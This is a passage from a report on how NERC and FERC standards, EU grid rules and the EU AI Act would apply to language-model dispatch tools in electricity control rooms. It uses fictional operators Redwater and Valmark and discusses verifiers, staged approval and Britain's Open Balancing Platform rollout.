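Most of the requirements behind such a review are in two NERC standards, TOP-010 for transmission operators and balancing authorities and IRO-018 for reliability coordinators. Both took effect in April 2018. Their requirements are largely similar, and neither specifies a vendor or type of program.

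Each organization must have a procedure for the quality of its real-time data that includes criteria for judging quality, a way to show it to operators, and steps for working with data suppliers to fix problems. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators need a similar procedure for the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments. For instance, a transmission operator might set a maximum mismatch between the state estimator's solution and the measurements, and display a warning when a solution exceeds it.

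The third requirement is an alarm process monitor, which notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. NERC's technical guidance for the two standards recommends designing the monitor so that a stalled alarm processor cannot also disable it, and gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" programs as examples. In a heartbeat design, the alarm processor sends a signal every few seconds, and a separate program sounds a warning when the signal stops.

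A real-time assessment evaluates the grid as it is now and as it would be after a contingency. It must reflect load, generation, outages, equipment ratings, the status of protection systems and other inputs. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must ensure that one takes place at least every 30 minutes. They may use their own software or a third party's service, and if the usual contingency program fails, they can perform the assessment another way.

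An operator that dispatches every five minutes but assesses the grid only every thirty, the legal minimum, issues about six sets of targets between assessments. A verifier that relied on the latest assessment could be checking the sixth set against outdated grid conditions. After the blackout, NERC imposed a stricter ten-minute interval on FirstEnergy. Large operators usually run assessments far more often than the minimum, but the standards don't require a fresh study for each proposal, which a language model's verifier would need.

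Redwater is only a balancing authority, so the real-time assessment and the rules on the quality of analysis don't apply to it. It must look after its data and monitor its alarm processor, while its transmission operator and reliability coordinator study the lines. A verifier for Redwater's agent would need their grid model or their results. Standard TOP-003 lets a balancing authority specify the data it needs for its analysis and monitoring, so Redwater could try to include the verifier's data in that specification. ReliabilityFirst lists new versions of the standard taking effect on October 1, 2026, and in April 2029.

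### Judging the result instead of the tool

Some standards are even less concerned with tools. BAL-001 judges a balancing authority by its area control error, whatever produced it. Using the same symbols as for the European controller in 2019, the main test can be written as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\;\overline{\left(\frac{\mathrm{ACE}}{K}\,\Delta f\right)}\le 1 .$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the deviation from 60 Hz, $\varepsilon$ is a target for the size of those deviations (0.018 Hz in the eastern grid), and the bar denotes an average over every minute of the past 12 months. The product is positive when the area's error pushes frequency further from normal and negative when it pushes frequency back toward normal.

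An advantage of this test is that Redwater would have to pass it with or without a language model, and nobody has to understand the agent to measure the imbalance. But rare mistakes barely change a yearly average. Suppose $K$ is 600 MW per hertz, and the agent chooses a bad forecast correction that leaves Redwater with a control error of +300 MW for 25 minutes while frequency is 0.02 Hz too high. Each of those minutes scores about 31, against a limit of 1 for the average, but all 25 together raise the yearly average by only about 0.0015. BAL-001 also sets a limit that tightens as frequency moves away from normal, but a balancing authority violates it only by exceeding it for more than 30 minutes in a row. Redwater would pass both tests, and could repeat the mistake many times before failing the first.

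Availability targets have a similar weakness. BAL-005 requires the system that calculates area control error to be available for 99.5% of each year, which allows about 44 hours of outage. TenneT's controller would have counted as available throughout its 44-hour measurement failure in 2019, because it kept running. A procedure for detecting frozen data addresses that failure much more directly than an uptime target does.

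### Why the standards don't prescribe tools

NERC came close to writing a list of compulsory programs. After the 2003 Task Force recommended that the industry evaluate and adopt better real-time tools, NERC set up a group of specialists to survey what control rooms were using. In 2008 the group proposed a mandatory "reliability toolbox" of telemetry, alarm tools, a program that works out how the network is connected, a state estimator and contingency analysis.

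FERC had already taken up the subject in Order 693, which approved the first 83 mandatory reliability standards in 2007. In that order, FERC directed NERC to require a minimum set of tools for reliability coordinators and proposed something similar for transmission operators. Some utilities objected to having particular tools prescribed. FERC replied that it meant the minimum capabilities operators need to deal with real-time situations, not specific sets of tools. NERC began a drafting project on this basis in 2009. FERC approved the resulting standards, TOP-010 and IRO-018, in 2016, and they took effect in 2018, more than 14 years after the blackout.

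In the meantime, another blackout, on September 8, 2011, had left about 2.7 million customers without power after a disturbance in Arizona and Southern California. FERC and NERC found that the contingency program at one utility, the Imperial Irrigation District, had correctly predicted that losing one transformer would overload another, but the operator wasn't watching the results. The utility would still have complied with a rule that only required it to have the program.

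The half-hourly assessment developed separately. Reliability coordinators have had to perform it since 2011, and transmission operators since 2017. Because the requirement specifies an evaluation and how often to perform it, an operator can replace its contingency program without waiting for a change to the standard.

### Does this approach suit language models?

The slow pace of standards development is a good reason not to write standards around specific products. If a requirement written around GPT-4o took 14 years, as TOP-010 did, it would reach control rooms long after everyone had stopped using that model. The cyber security rules are a recent example of standards that were too specific. FERC (2026) approved changes to them so that utilities could securely use virtualization (running several virtual computers on one machine) "and other new technologies", although virtualization was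 already decades old.

Technology-neutral standards also keep responsibility with the utility. If regulators certified a language model for dispatch, a utility could cite the certificate in its defense when something went wrong. Under the present arrangement, Redwater has to show that its people, procedures and software work together. Most of what went wrong at FirstEnergy in 2003 involved how these worked together, which a product test wouldn't cover.

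But some failures originate in the product. General Electric, which supplied FirstEnergy's alarm program, later traced the stall to a timing error in software that other utilities also used. The software had run for more than three million hours without the error appearing. Reviewing utilities one at a time is a poor way to find such a fault. It would be even worse if 20 balancing authorities rented the same language model, because one bad update could affect all of them in the same hour, even if reviewers had found each organization well run.

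Flexible wording also has drawbacks. In the same 2026 decision, FERC was concerned that the phrase "per system capability" let utilities decide for themselves when an exception applied, and it directed NERC to develop clear criteria. TOP-010 gives utilities comparable discretion, since they write and then follow their own criteria for data and analysis. That works reasonably well for state estimators because engineers broadly agree on what a bad solution looks like. They have had much less time to agree on what a bad language model proposal looks like, beyond obvious limit violations.

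The bigger gap is that these standards have no category for the agent's proposals, which are neither real-time data nor the analysis behind a real-time assessment. If the agent's summary omits the one alarm that matters, that isn't an alarm processor failure either, because the processor worked correctly. Redwater could have excellent procedures for everything TOP-010 covers and still have none for the agent's output.

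The problem is in the list of capabilities, and NERC could fix it without naming a product. It could require any organization whose software proposes control actions to have criteria for the quality of those proposals, a way of showing operators which checks each proposal passed, and a procedure for when the checks fail. The same requirement would apply to language models, optimizers and any later tools. It wouldn't solve the problem of many utilities sharing one faulty model, which seems to require some testing of the product itself.

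### What NERC and FERC have said about AI in operations

NERC made its first substantial statement on the subject in April 2024, in response to a request for information from the US Department of Energy. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* gave a "preliminary view" that AI could enhance many operating tasks, including economic dispatch, state estimation and voltage control. A footnote cites a 2016 slide presentation and adds that NERC had also reviewed some information generated by AI, which is weak support for such a long list. The comments were explicitly about benefits, although NERC also committed to monitoring the risks.

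One benefit NERC expected from AI tools was that less experienced operators could perform the tasks of senior ones, which would ease a shortage of skilled staff. This would worry a certification team, because operators who need the tool to do senior work can't do that work when the tool fails. The more a control room relies on such operators, the harder it becomes to show that it can work without the software.

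NERC's later distinction between decision support, co-pilot use and active control is more useful for a review, but it adds no requirement to the standards.

FERC's annual reliability conferences have mainly been about matters other than AI-assisted dispatch. In October 2025 the commissioners opened with the risks from data centers and load growth, according to ReliabilityFirst's *State Energy Insights* (2025). For the conference of October 21, 2026, FERC (2026) announced a policy discussion on the reliability and security of the grid, and afterwards invited written comments. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026), an account from one of the participants, is also mainly about data centers. It describes trials in which they reduce their consumption when the grid is short of power, but does not mention AI as a tool for dispatchers.

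FERC's staff also hold a regular conference on power-system software. FERC (2026) describes the July 2026 meeting as a chance for grid operators, software developers and researchers to exchange ideas. The conference would be a good place to discuss language models, but it has no role in approving them.

Grid operators are also asking how AI fits under the rules. The grid operator PJM, a regional transmission organization (RTO), held a meeting on AI six days before FERC's conference. Le Xie, a member of PJM's board, urged "responsible optimism" and asked the speakers to consider AI in an environment of regulatory compliance (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

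Headlines about "AI reliability standards" usually refer to rules for data centers as electricity customers, not to AI used in dispatch. Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026) describes proposed rules for data centers and cryptocurrency miners, with a threshold of 50 MW and a connection at 100 kV or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals on such loads in November 2026. The concern is that many data centers can disconnect from the grid at once. On July 22, 2026, about 3,900 MW of large loads in PJM's area switched to backup generation after routine transmission events, according to PJM Inside Lines.

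These rules would cover a data center that houses a language model, but not the advice the model gives a dispatcher. The two subjects overlap when a control room rents its model from a distant data center, because the control room then needs that data center to stay online during the disturbances in which dispatchers most want help.

No AI standard for dispatch appears to be close. In July 2026, ReliabilityFirst listed 21 new or revised standards due to take effect between October 2026 and July 2029. Thirteen concern cyber security, and none of the 21 titles refers to AI in operations.

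## European rules for transmission operators and the EU AI Act

A European transmission system operator that wanted to use a language model in its control room would have to comply with two sets of rules. The grid rules cover the operator's capabilities, much as NERC's standards do. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, covers the AI system itself. It comes closer to product certification than anything in North America, although for grid software the provider normally assesses its own system.

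### Tools, contingency analysis and training

The main grid rules are in the System Operation Guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, which is binding law in every member state despite its name. Article 24 requires each TSO to keep certain tools available, reliable and redundant, including the state estimator, the means of controlling circuit breakers and the software for security analysis. Each TSO must also have a plan for the loss of its critical tools and review it at least once a year. Like NERC's standards, the guideline has no procedure for approving a new program.

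In real time, TSOs must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, half the interval NERC allows. Each TSO draws up its own contingency list, which must include elements of neighboring grids that affect its own. When the analysis shows a problem, the TSO prepares a remedial action such as redispatch or switching. It should prefer effective and economical actions, but it must also consider what could go wrong while carrying them out, such as a short circuit during switching. A language model that ranked its proposals only by cost and the overload they remove would miss these risks. If an action affects a neighboring grid, the TSO must coordinate with that grid's operator, so a verifier that knows only the home grid could not approve the action alone.

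The guideline also gives TSOs a good reason not to depend on a language model. If the tools in Article 24 fail for more than 30 minutes, the grid is legally in an emergency state, even when every flow and voltage is normal. If a TSO relied on a language model for security analysis, an outage at the model's vendor could put the grid in that state. The TSO would also need a backup, and a second copy of the same model would be a poor one because it would tend to make the same mistakes. It seems much easier to keep conventional tools that can do the whole job and treat the model as an extra.

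TSOs report disturbances on ENTSO-E's Incident Classification Scale, which runs from 0 for an anomaly to 3 for a major incident such as the Iberian blackout. The scale's category for the loss of tools counts only tools that are unavailable, so a language model could give bad advice for a week without appearing in it. NERC's availability target has the same weakness. The bad advice would show up in the incident statistics only if it led to something else on the scale, such as a violation of operating limits.

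Each TSO trains and certifies its own control-room staff, whereas North American operators take an exam set by NERC. A TSO's certificate is valid for at most five years, and staff without one may not work unsupervised. The training has to cover the systems that staff use on the job and how to respond to exceptional situations, so a TSO would have to add the language model to its program. The guideline doesn't specifically require staff to practice working without the model, although a sensible TSO would include this.

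The European Union's cybersecurity code for electricity, Regulation 2024/1366, adds security requirements for companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border flows. The *Supporting document risk assessment methodology* describes an EU-wide assessment that identifies the processes that matter for grid security, estimates the possible effects of a cyberattack on their information, and sets thresholds for classifying companies as "high-impact" or "critical-impact". Those companies must apply security controls to themselves and their supply chains, which could include the vendor of a language model. But the risk assessments may be limited to cyberattacks, so they may not cover a harmful mistake that no attacker caused.

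### The AI Act's high-risk test

Most of the AI Act's requirements concern "high-risk" systems and fall on two kinds of company. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. As the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so an American vendor selling to a European TSO has to comply.

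Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. For a control-room tool, the test comes down to three questions:

1. Will a "critical entity" use the tool to run the electricity supply?
2. Is the tool a safety component?
3. If so, does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?

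It is usually easy to determine whether a TSO is a critical entity. Member states designate critical entities under a separate directive on resilience, and a national grid operator is an obvious candidate. The same software would not be high-risk at a company without the designation. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that companies need not tell their suppliers whether they have been designated and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents.

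It is much harder to determine whether a tool is a safety component, partly because legislators changed the definition in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, optimization or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

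The European Commission's guidance is narrower. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* was published on May 19, 2026, and was open for comment until July 23. In *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the Florence School of Regulation expects the final version by the end of 2026, so the draft still seems to be the latest version as of early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

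According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft limits the term "safety component" to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Such a system might detect situations that could directly cause physical harm, limit the harm, or supervise another system that performs a safety function. Software that only informs, supports or optimizes does not qualify. This follows recital 55 of the Act, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A fire alarm in a data center is the standard example, since the data center can run without one.

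That description suits alarms better than dispatch. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a collection of examples from the draft, also uses the same fact in opposite ways. It classifies a system that spots overweight loads on weak bridges as high-risk, while noting that the bridge can be managed without the system. It classifies traffic-flow analysis as not high-risk and notes that traffic systems can function without it.

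The larger problem is the draft guidelines' use of the word "directly". In one example, the Commission accepts that a malfunction in an AI forecast of grid imbalances could lead to poor dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but still classifies the forecast as not high-risk because it lacks a direct link to harm. The amended law defines a safety component as a system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", without the word "directly". A widespread blackout does endanger people, including anyone who relies on a ventilator at home. The draft came out two months before the amendment, so the final guidelines may have to revisit this example. Until then, providers should be careful about relying on it.

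Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also perform a limited task, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory one, or improving work a person has already finished. The provider must document why the exemption applies and register the system, whereas a tool that was never a safety component needs neither step. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use in critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the grid does more than a narrow supporting task.

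### Three control-room tools

Valmark, a fictional transmission system operator that its government has designated a critical entity, is considering three uses of a language model. The least ambitious is summarizing hundreds of alarms in a few sentences.

In the Commission's examples, an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it does so for a human operator to check them. An alarm summarizer for Valmark's dispatchers would match both descriptions.

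A third example is a system that warns the control center of likely outages. The Commission does not consider it high-risk because it is only one of several safeguards and a false warning would not cause an outage. The second reason does not cover missed warnings, which can be far more dangerous. In 2003, for example, FirstEnergy's operators stopped getting alarms about real problems.

The point about several safeguards is more convincing, and it suggests a practical test. If Valmark's dispatchers keep the full alarm list in front of them and use the summary alongside it, Valmark has a good argument that the summarizer isn't a safety component. If the summary replaces the list, an omitted alarm could leave a serious overload unnoticed, and the failure part of the definition would probably apply. Article 6(3) would be a weak fallback because, although summarizing can be a preparatory task,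 this summary is meant to influence what dispatchers look at first.

Valmark's second candidate is a redispatch adviser, whose proposals a dispatcher can issue or reject. Its classification could depend on what the adviser decides. Suppose conventional software has already found three secure plans that cost €40,000, €55,000 and €70,000, and the adviser only recommends one of them. Its worst mistake would then cost €30,000, and it looks like an optimizer. If the adviser has to devise the plan itself, its purpose is to keep equipment within safe limits, even if it is called an "assistant". That purpose is close to the Commission's description of a safety function.

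The Commission says it leaves out demand forecasts partly because other systems handle the core safety functions separately. Valmark could argue that a verifier exempts its adviser for the same reason, since the verifier checks every proposal and should keep bad ones from reaching the grid. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the verifier has an accurate grid model, which MISO lacked in 2003. It would also be odd if adding a safeguard exempted a dangerous system from the rules on safeguards. Valmark would be wise to treat the adviser as high-risk and present the verifier as its main way of complying.

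The third candidate, an agent that sends commands to power plants and breakers, is almost certainly high-risk. In its traffic examples, the Commission considers a system that adjusts the traffic lights high-risk, unlike analysis that changes nothing by itself. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade-press article, also reads the law as covering AI for load distribution, grid stability and switching. A wrong command can damage equipment or cut off customers, so the agent would meet the failure part of the definition, even though Valmark might point out that dispatch is necessary for the grid to function, unlike the protective extras in recital 55. Article 6(3) offers no realistic exemption for a system that acts on its own output.

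Having a person give final approval probably wouldn't change the system's classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular to conclude that a system isn't high-risk because it has oversight.

### What a high-risk provider has to do

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. For Valmark's redispatch adviser, this means identifying foreseeable failures, such as a frozen meter or an outdated line limit, reducing the risks and testing what remains. The provider must set the metrics and probabilistic thresholds for these tests in advance, but the Act doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

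Training, validation and test data have to be relevant and sufficiently representative. This is manageable for a small model trained on one grid's records, but difficult for a large language model, because Valmark can't inspect the huge amount of text the model was trained on. But it can control the data it uses for any further training and for testing. Test cases drawn only from quiet days would be a clear defect, since redispatch matters most when the grid is under stress.

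The technical documentation must describe the system well enough for an authority to judge whether it complies. The system must log events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Dispatchers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

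Accuracy must be "appropriate" to the purpose, and the provider must state it in the instructions for use. A provider could in principle declare a figure as low as 44%, the share of cases that Rojas and colleagues' agent fully resolved, if it could show that this was good enough for software that only suggests options and that the software did no harm in the other 56%. A careful provider would also publish how often proposals made things worse, because a dispatcher would learn more from that figure.

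As a deployer, Valmark must also follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and stop using it if it appears to present a risk. The provider must report any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

### The provider assesses itself

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider, not an outside body, assesses the system before it goes into service. The provider checks its own quality management, reviews the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. Systems for critical infrastructure go into a national register.

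The 2026 amendments include a list of specialties for notified bodies, the organizations that independently assess products. Among the uses in Annex III, the list currently covers only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. A company could still hire an outside expert to test a dispatch agent, but the result would not be an official certificate under the Act.

Self-assessment would be more convincing if there were detailed technical standards to assess against. A provider that follows the EU's harmonized standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of these standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Providers therefore have official guidance on how to organize their work, but much less on how to show that a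 language model is accurate enough for redispatch.

National authorities supervise the system once it is in service and can demand its documentation. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, but the 2026 amendments leave critical infrastructure to the member states. An authority that mostly deals with consumer products may know little about grids. This is less of a problem in Germany, where the government chose the grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, as the main authority.

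### When a TSO builds its own system

Many utilities would probably rent a language model and add their own instructions, grid data and software tools. If Valmark did this and used the result in its control room, it would be both provider and deployer, even if it never sold the system, because the Act counts first use for a company's own purposes as putting a system into service. It would have to write the documentation, assess the system and sign the declaration itself.

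Eurelectric (2025) asked the Commission to confirm whether a company that develops a high-risk system for its own use is a provider, and whether it would then also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The Act seems clear enough that such a company is a provider and that Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from the fundamental-rights assessment. Eurelectric also wanted a clearer definition of "substantial modification", which is a harder question. A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after such a modification, and a new version of the rented model could change the adviser's behavior considerably without any change to Valmark's own code.

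An operator that buys a finished product can still take on the provider's role. The draft guidelines treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to forbid safety-critical use in their terms. If Valmark used a general office assistant for redispatch despite such a ban, it would change the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

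The 2026 amendments complicate that position. Normally, the original vendor must help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the provider about information and technical access. It is unclear how the two rules interact when a vendor supplies a model but forbids its use in a control room. Valmark should settle this in the contract before it builds anything.

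Running a freely downloadable model on its own servers would make Valmark less dependent on a vendor, but might not reduce the paperwork. The rule on written agreements exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models. Read literally, it would require Valmark to have an agreement with the model's developer, who may have no interest in signing one.

### The timetable

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on July 8, 2026 and in force since July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027. Legislators cited missing standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Some general rules already apply, including a duty to support AI literacy among staff, though the amendments clarify that companies don't have to guarantee a particular level.

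If a system is in service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Valmark could start using its redispatch adviser in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as it left the design alone. But vendors often retire language models within a couple of years, and replacing the adviser's model would probably count as a significant change. The exemption therefore gives a TSO a reason to keep an old model in service, even though a newer one might well be safer.

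High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Several European TSOs are wholly or partly state-owned, and it isn't clear whether that makes them public authorities for this purpose.

### What the industry wants

Eurelectric wants the definition of high-risk to cover only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, leaving out supporting algorithms. Its main argument is that documentation and logging could make some projects uneconomic and force companies to shut down useful algorithms for lack of resources.

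This is a reasonable concern for a demand forecast, which a TSO can easily compare with actual demand an hour later. It is much weaker for a redispatch adviser, because the TSO would need most of the same tests and records to protect itself. The Florence School of Regulation notes that other stakeholders and researchers already consider the definition too narrow, because it may exempt uses such as demand-side management, in which software adjusts customers' consumption. Thousands of devices reacting to the same bad signal could disturb the grid even if each is harmless alone, so the effect on the grid is a better guide than whether a tool is "supportive".

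ENTSO-E, whose members would use these tools to run the grid, took a different approach in its November 2025 response to a Commission consultation on AI in energy. It called for safety standards designed for critical infrastructure, including requirements for auditability and resilience, and for clear liability rules for AI tools in control rooms. It also asked for simulators for training and validation, and for guarantees that AI would support human operators without displacing their oversight. Finally, it asked for certification mechanisms to close gaps in the present rules, so TSOs apparently see some value in relying on more than their own declaration.

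The AI Act doesn't cover liability, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on it. The EU's revised product liability law now covers software but, as the Florence School explains, not damage to the electricity network from an AI malfunction. National law determines who pays for that damage. If Valmark's adviser helped to destroy a transformer, Valmark's claim against the vendor would depend heavily on the contract and could turn out differently in Austria than in Spain. ENTSO-E's request is sensible because a vendor that has to pay for its mistakes has more reason to disclose how its model fails.

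Pisz-Weglarz's (2025) master's thesis at TU Wien, *Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators*, reviews the whole Act from a TSO's point of view. She found it unclear which operations count as managing and operating critical infrastructure, how to define a safety component, and how a TSO should assess its own AI risks without official guidance. She proposes first rating the operation as high, medium or low risk, and then judging how critical the AI is within it. Valmark's alarm summarizer and command-sending agent could belong to the same high-risk operation but get different results in the second step. The Commission's draft has since answered some of these questions, particularly which companies are covered, but its conflicting examples on anomaly detection leave the definition of a safety component about as uncertain as before.

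Pisz-Weglarz also built a compliance process on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and added controls where the standard did not meet the Act's requirements. The process is useful while harmonized standards are missing, but following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance.

Some researchers would replace the yes-or-no classification with a score. Heymann, Huang and colleagues, in *AI systems in the energy sector* (2026), ranked six AI systems for electricity transmission by criteria such as whether the task is critical and whether the model retrains itself. One of the researchers works at RTE, the French TSO. Their method compares the systems in pairs. With yes-or-no criteria, the standard version of the calculation reduces to

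$$\phi(a)=\sum_j w_j\left(x_j(a)-\bar{x}_j\right),$$

where $x_j(a)$ is 1 if system $a$ has risk $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ is the weight of that risk, and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average for the other systems. The ranking was fairly stable when the researchers varied the weights, with two of the six systems having a chance below 20% of moving by one place. This doesn't test whether the yes-or-no answers themselves were right.

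Heymann and colleagues suggest that regulators could set cut-off values above which certain requirements apply. A cut-off on $\phi$ would be a mistake, because the score depends on the comparison group. Suppose critical tasks have a weight of 0.6 and self-retraining 0.4. An agent with both risks scores 0.6 next to a forecaster that only retrains itself, but 0 next to an identical agent, although it is equally dangerous in both cases. A regulator could avoid this by using the weighted sum without the average. That would give Valmark's three tools different scores, and the requirements could increase gradually.

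Great Britain is outside the AI Act. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on ethical AI use in the energy sector in May 2025. The guidance recommends clear governance, risk assessment in proportion to the use, and competent staff. It creates no new obligations, so the British system operator would still have to justify using a language model under its existing license and security duties.

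## How grid operators have approved automated tools so far

Grid rules in North America and Europe require operators to have working tools, but let them decide when a new tool is ready. Operators usually decide this in stages, starting with tests that cannot affect the grid and only later letting the tool's output reach power plants. None of the rules described so far requires this sequence, but a regulator reviewing a language model would probably want to know which stages it had passed.

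### The usual stages

Operators start with offline study, in which engineers run the tool on test grids whose behavior they know. This takes few resources and quickly exposes basic mistakes. Much of the published work on language model agents for the grid has not gone beyond this stage, including Rojas and colleagues' test on 39 simulated contingencies.

Next, engineers replay past days by feeding the tool recorded data and comparing its proposals with what the operators actually did. Recorded data includes missing readings and odd plant behavior that test grids tend to leave out. Ordinary days and unpublished near misses are better tests of a language model than famous disturbances, because the model may have seen the official investigations of those disturbances in training. A replay of the August 14, 2003 blackout, for example, would partly test the model's memory.

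In shadow operation, the tool runs on live data alongside the existing process without acting on the grid. This shows whether it is fast enough and how it handles a failed data link. But shadow operation can hide errors that would build up in live use, because the existing process keeps correcting the grid. Suppose demand rises by 100 MW every five minutes, and a new tool that uses only the forecast change always schedules 90 MW of additional generation. In shadow operation, it is 10 MW short each time, which looks tolerable. In live use, the shortfall would reach 120 MW within an hour, and automatic generation control would have to cover it.

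Advisory use comes next. TenneT's GridOptions, for example, suggests switching actions to relieve congestion expected the following day, and operators choose among them. Working a day ahead gives them time to study each option properly, which a five-minute dispatch cycle doesn't.

In the last stage, the tool acts automatically within narrow limits, with a manual fallback. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) suggests such a fallback for actions with serious consequences, such as autonomous protection of equipment, while customers' energy reports can be more automated.

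These stages all take money and staff. Large utilities can use their own testbeds and work with research institutions, as Stewart and colleagues note, but small ones often buy finished products and have little power to make vendors change them. A small utility might have to rely on trials that the vendor ran on another grid. Those trials are useful evidence about the software, but they don't show how it behaves with the small utility's data and staff.

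### What an American tariff controls

American market operators approve the output of their dispatch software case by case. In 2019, PJM's approvals took 2.5 seconds, so they can only have been a check for obvious problems. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) lets its operators block the entire solution for a five-minute interval, including the prices, before it goes out.

FERC approves the operator's tariff, not the individual dispatch solutions or the program that produces them. The tariff is a legally binding document that sets the market's rates and rules, including which offers the operator must consider, how prices follow from the dispatch and who pays for what. An operator must normally file a tariff change at least 60 days before it takes effect, and FERC can reject it. Provisions that significantly affect rates or terms of service belong in the tariff, but details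 can go into manuals, which PJM revises with its members without a FERC filing.

FERC's control over prices can still affect dispatch. PJM used to calculate prices from the latest approved dispatch solution, even though that solution was for a time several minutes later. A plant could therefore follow an instruction for one interval and receive a price meant for another. In January 2020, FERC put a separate pricing reform on hold because of this mismatch, although the optimizer had not malfunctioned and no line had been overloaded. PJM aligned its pricing and dispatch intervals in November 2021.

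PJM could probably let a language model recommend which of several solutions to approve without changing its tariff. It would have a much weaker case for letting the model choose how much reserve to buy or which offers to ignore, because the tariff governs those decisions. Even a recommendation could lead to a dispute, since the Federal Power Act forbids undue preference between customers and the owner of a cheap plant might ask why it wasn't chosen. With an optimizer, PJM can point to the constraints and prices that produced the result. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but it may not give the real reason for the model's choice.

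The tariff is therefore a useful check on unfair or expensive dispatch but a weak one on unsafe dispatch, because operators can't undo damage to a transformer afterward the way they can correct some wrong prices.

### Britain's Open Balancing Platform

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), called National Grid ESO until 2024, runs Great Britain's electricity system and has been replacing its dispatch software in stages since December 2023. The new software, the Open Balancing Platform, uses conventional optimizers, not a language model. NESO has published a lot about the rollout, including some of its problems.

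In Britain's Balancing Mechanism, owners of power plants and batteries offer to raise or lower their output at stated prices, and the control room accepts the offers it needs. Engineers used to choose units and send instructions by hand, which became impractical as the number of small batteries grew. The first stage of a new platform covered only batteries and other units smaller than 50 MW. At the launch, National Grid ESO (2023) announced that the platform gave engineers an optimized list of units and let them send hundreds of instructions to those units by pressing one button. A National Grid ESO roadmap set a target of up to 300 instructions within a minute.

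The platform went live on December 12, 2023, and a fault soon appeared in the part that handles batteries. According to the market analysis firm Modo Energy, the fault involved small actions at prices as high as £99,000 per MWh, which is £8,250 for one megawatt over five minutes. The operator later reintroduced bulk dispatch for batteries.

An optimizer can overpay for power even when its arithmetic is correct. If it must find exactly 200 MW and the reasonably priced offers total 199 MW, it will buy the last megawatt at almost any price. An engineer would accept being one megawatt short. This may not be what happened in Britain, but a verifier that tested only line limits and voltages would have approved such a purchase. A language model's verifier should therefore also enforce a cost limit.

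The staged launch helped contain the problem because large power stations were still on the old system and the control room could still dispatch batteries without the new tool. If NESO had replaced everything on the same night, it would have had to choose between using a faulty optimizer and working without one.

Live use also exposed more mundane problems, some of them caused by the rule that Balancing Mechanism instructions must start and stop at a whole megawatt and a whole minute. A unit that is already changing its output by 20 MW over seven minutes is never at a whole megawatt on a whole minute in between. The software may therefore have to shift the instruction, which can break another of the unit's limits and make the instruction void. By September 2024, after repairs, void instructions made up less than 0.1% of the volume, according to NESO's *Answers to your questions*. A language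 model that drafts instructions would face similar formatting rules, and offline tests on a textbook grid would miss most of them.

For the first two years, the old and new software were used together. An older algorithm calculated the cheapest balance for the whole country, and the control room turned its recommendations into a target for each group of units. The new platform then chose units to meet the target and sent the instructions automatically. Until October 2024 the old algorithm produced no usable recommendations for batteries, so engineers estimated that target by hand. An error in their estimate could make the platform dispatch the wrong total, even if it chose the right batteries.

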